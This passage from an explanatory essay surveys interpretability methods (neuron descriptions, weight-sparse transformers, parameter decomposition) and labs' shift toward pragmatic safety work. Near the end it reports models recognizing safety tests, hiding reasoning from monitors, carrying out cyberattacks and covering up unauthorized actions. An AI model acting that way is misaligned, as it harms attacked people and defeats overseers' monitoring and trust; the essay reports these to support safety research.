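In the technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published in November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its MLPs into many smaller networks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. They grouped the situations in which a neuron is active into "modes" according to what it does in each one, tracing which earlier neurons drive it and how later neurons use its output. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some were polysemantic.

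They also tested how much the weak activations matter by removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each forward pass. This raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, which suggests that most of them can usually be ignored. But the remaining 7.8% can still be a large number. If a model computed 100,000 such activations for a token, 7,800 would remain, whereas the largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku averages 235 active features per token. A small average rise in loss could also hide larger effects on rare kinds of text.

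AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- A judge model used a description to tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values into the network recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.
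- A model wrote text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The second and third tests are more demanding than the first. Random text is usually about something else, so even a vague description can separate it from a neuron's strongest examples. Also, when strong firing is rare, most of an accurate judge's flags can be wrong. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on one passage in 1,000, and the judge misclassifies 5% of passages of each kind. In 100,000 passages, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be right.

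Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that the descriptions also work best in those ranges. This makes the descriptions useful for learning a neuron's main role, but less so for ruling out unwanted behavior, which could depend on weak activations or an unusual combination of neurons.

Neel Nanda raised a similar objection to the October essay. According to Hindustan Times, he worried that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. He called the work interesting but, according to IBTimes UK, "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

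Others, including several OpenAI employees, were far more enthusiastic. One anonymous employee thought it might eventually be seen as a major moment in the history of science. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* (2026) reports that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. The employees may still be right, but their praise is weaker evidence than an independent replication would be.

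A replacement model might still be useful even if every neuron had only one function, because many neurons can share a function, and a circuit with 30 neurons for Texas is harder to read than one with a single Texas feature. *ADAG* addresses this by grouping neurons after tracing them. The practical choice may then be between grouping the model's own units for each set of prompts, which keeps the original computation, and training a dictionary that does much of the grouping in advance, which gives shorter graphs but adds errors.

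### Training a model to have few connections

Another approach is to train a language model whose circuits are simple from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few input and output connections.

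For each of 20 simple tasks, they removed as many units as possible while keeping performance on the task above a fixed standard. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with the same overall loss. They were also simple enough to describe in full. In one task, for example, the model has to close a string in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it:

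1. One neuron in an early MLP detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as a key, so it attends to the opening mark.
3. The same head uses the second neuron's output as a value, so it copies the type of mark to the end of the string.

This explains why the head attends where it does, which an ordinary attribution graph leaves out. The circuit also consists of the model's own weights, so it has no reconstruction errors. But Gao and colleagues estimate that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability. They also found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the models interpretable.

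The larger problem is that this approach explains a different model from the ones people use. A sparse model and an ordinary one might solve the same task in different ways, just as a replacement model can differ from its original. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained small maps between a sparse model's activations and an existing model's. They regard these results as preliminary, and the maps reintroduce the approximation errors that training a sparse model avoids. Looking only for the smallest circuit can also mislead.

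### Decomposing the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition explains an existing model by splitting its weights into simpler pieces. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey write each weight matrix as a sum of pieces that each read along one direction and write along another:

$$W = \sum_c u_c\, v_c^{T}$$

A matrix can be split into more pieces than it has rows or columns. Training pushes the pieces to add up to the original matrix, with only a few of them mattering on any one input.

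For example, suppose a layer has this matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = 1.5 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + 0.5 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

On the input (1, 1), the first piece gives (3, 3) and the second gives (0, 0), so only the first matters. On (1, −1), the first gives (0, 0) and the second gives (1, −1), so only the second matters. The matrix could also be split into its two rows, which add up to the original too, but both pieces would then matter for both inputs. If the data contain mainly these two inputs, the first split is a better description of what the layer does.

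To find such pieces, the method predicts an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for each piece on each input. It multiplies the piece by a random number between $g_c$ and 1 and checks whether the model's output stays the same. A piece can therefore shrink by any amount if its importance is 0, but stays intact if its importance is 1. Another term in the loss keeps the importances low. On the input (1, 1), the second piece in the example can have an importance of 0 because scaling it never changes the output.

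The pieces must add up to the weights the model uses, which is a stricter requirement than reproducing an MLP's output. A transcoder that matches the output on the training data may still have learned a different function. The method can also be applied to attention matrices, so it doesn't have to take attention patterns as given. However, pieces that add up exactly may still be the wrong ones, as the two ways of splitting the example matrix show. The random scaling also tests only some combinations of pieces, and only on inputs from the training data.

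Parameter decomposition offers a stronger link to the original computation than CLTs do, but it is also hard to scale. Training has to run the model repeatedly with different random scalings, and someone still has to work out what each piece does. Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on toy models, where they could compare the pieces with known mechanisms, but they did not show that it could explain computation in a realistic model. Researchers have already used CLTs on a commercial language model.

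### What safety teams need from interpretability

The choice of units matters less if simpler tools can answer the questions that safety teams ask. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now prefers to work directly on problems that matter for the safe development of advanced AI and to measure its progress with experiments.

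In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gave Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example. The model often recognized that researchers were testing it, which made its good behavior in safety tests harder to trust. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on contrasting prompts, used the difference to suppress this recognition, and checked whether the model then behaved worse. This required only a direction in the residual stream that they could change, not a complete circuit.

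A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, posted on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. CLTs and attribution graphs were central to that programme. The team now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing a model's cognition at other levels of abstraction.

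One reason is that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This makes it more urgent to develop monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

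The team also has to investigate actual incidents. Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. To explain such behavior, investigators need to know what the model represented when it acted and which parts of the context influenced its decision. Lindsey also wants interpretability to help predict how training will shape a model's alignment.

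These reasons concern what safety work needs soon, so they aren't evidence that attribution graphs give wrong answers. If anything, hidden reasoning makes it more important to find intermediate steps, like Texas, that a model doesn't write down. But graphs are poorly suited to monitoring because they take too long to build and read, and they give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of prompts. They fit investigations better, since a team can spend days on one serious incident. Scale is still a difficulty, because at 235 active features per token, a 50,000-token transcript would have almost 12 million feature nodes. Each would need its own backward pass unless investigators could narrow down the part that mattered.

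Anthropic has also developed the Jacobian lens, a tool for reading unwritten intermediate steps that needs less compute. For each layer, it takes the Jacobians that describe how small changes at that layer affect the model later on, and averages them over many token positions. Researchers can apply the resulting linear map to the layer's activations to read out the concepts they represent. Anthropic's October 2026 update describes an improved version that sorts the activations into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster, and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readouts. In the team's tests, this version revealed the intermediate values in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens, though the team presents this as early work. Such a lens could show that a model represents Texas before it answers "Austin", but researchers would still need an intervention or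 a graph to find out whether Texas led to the answer.
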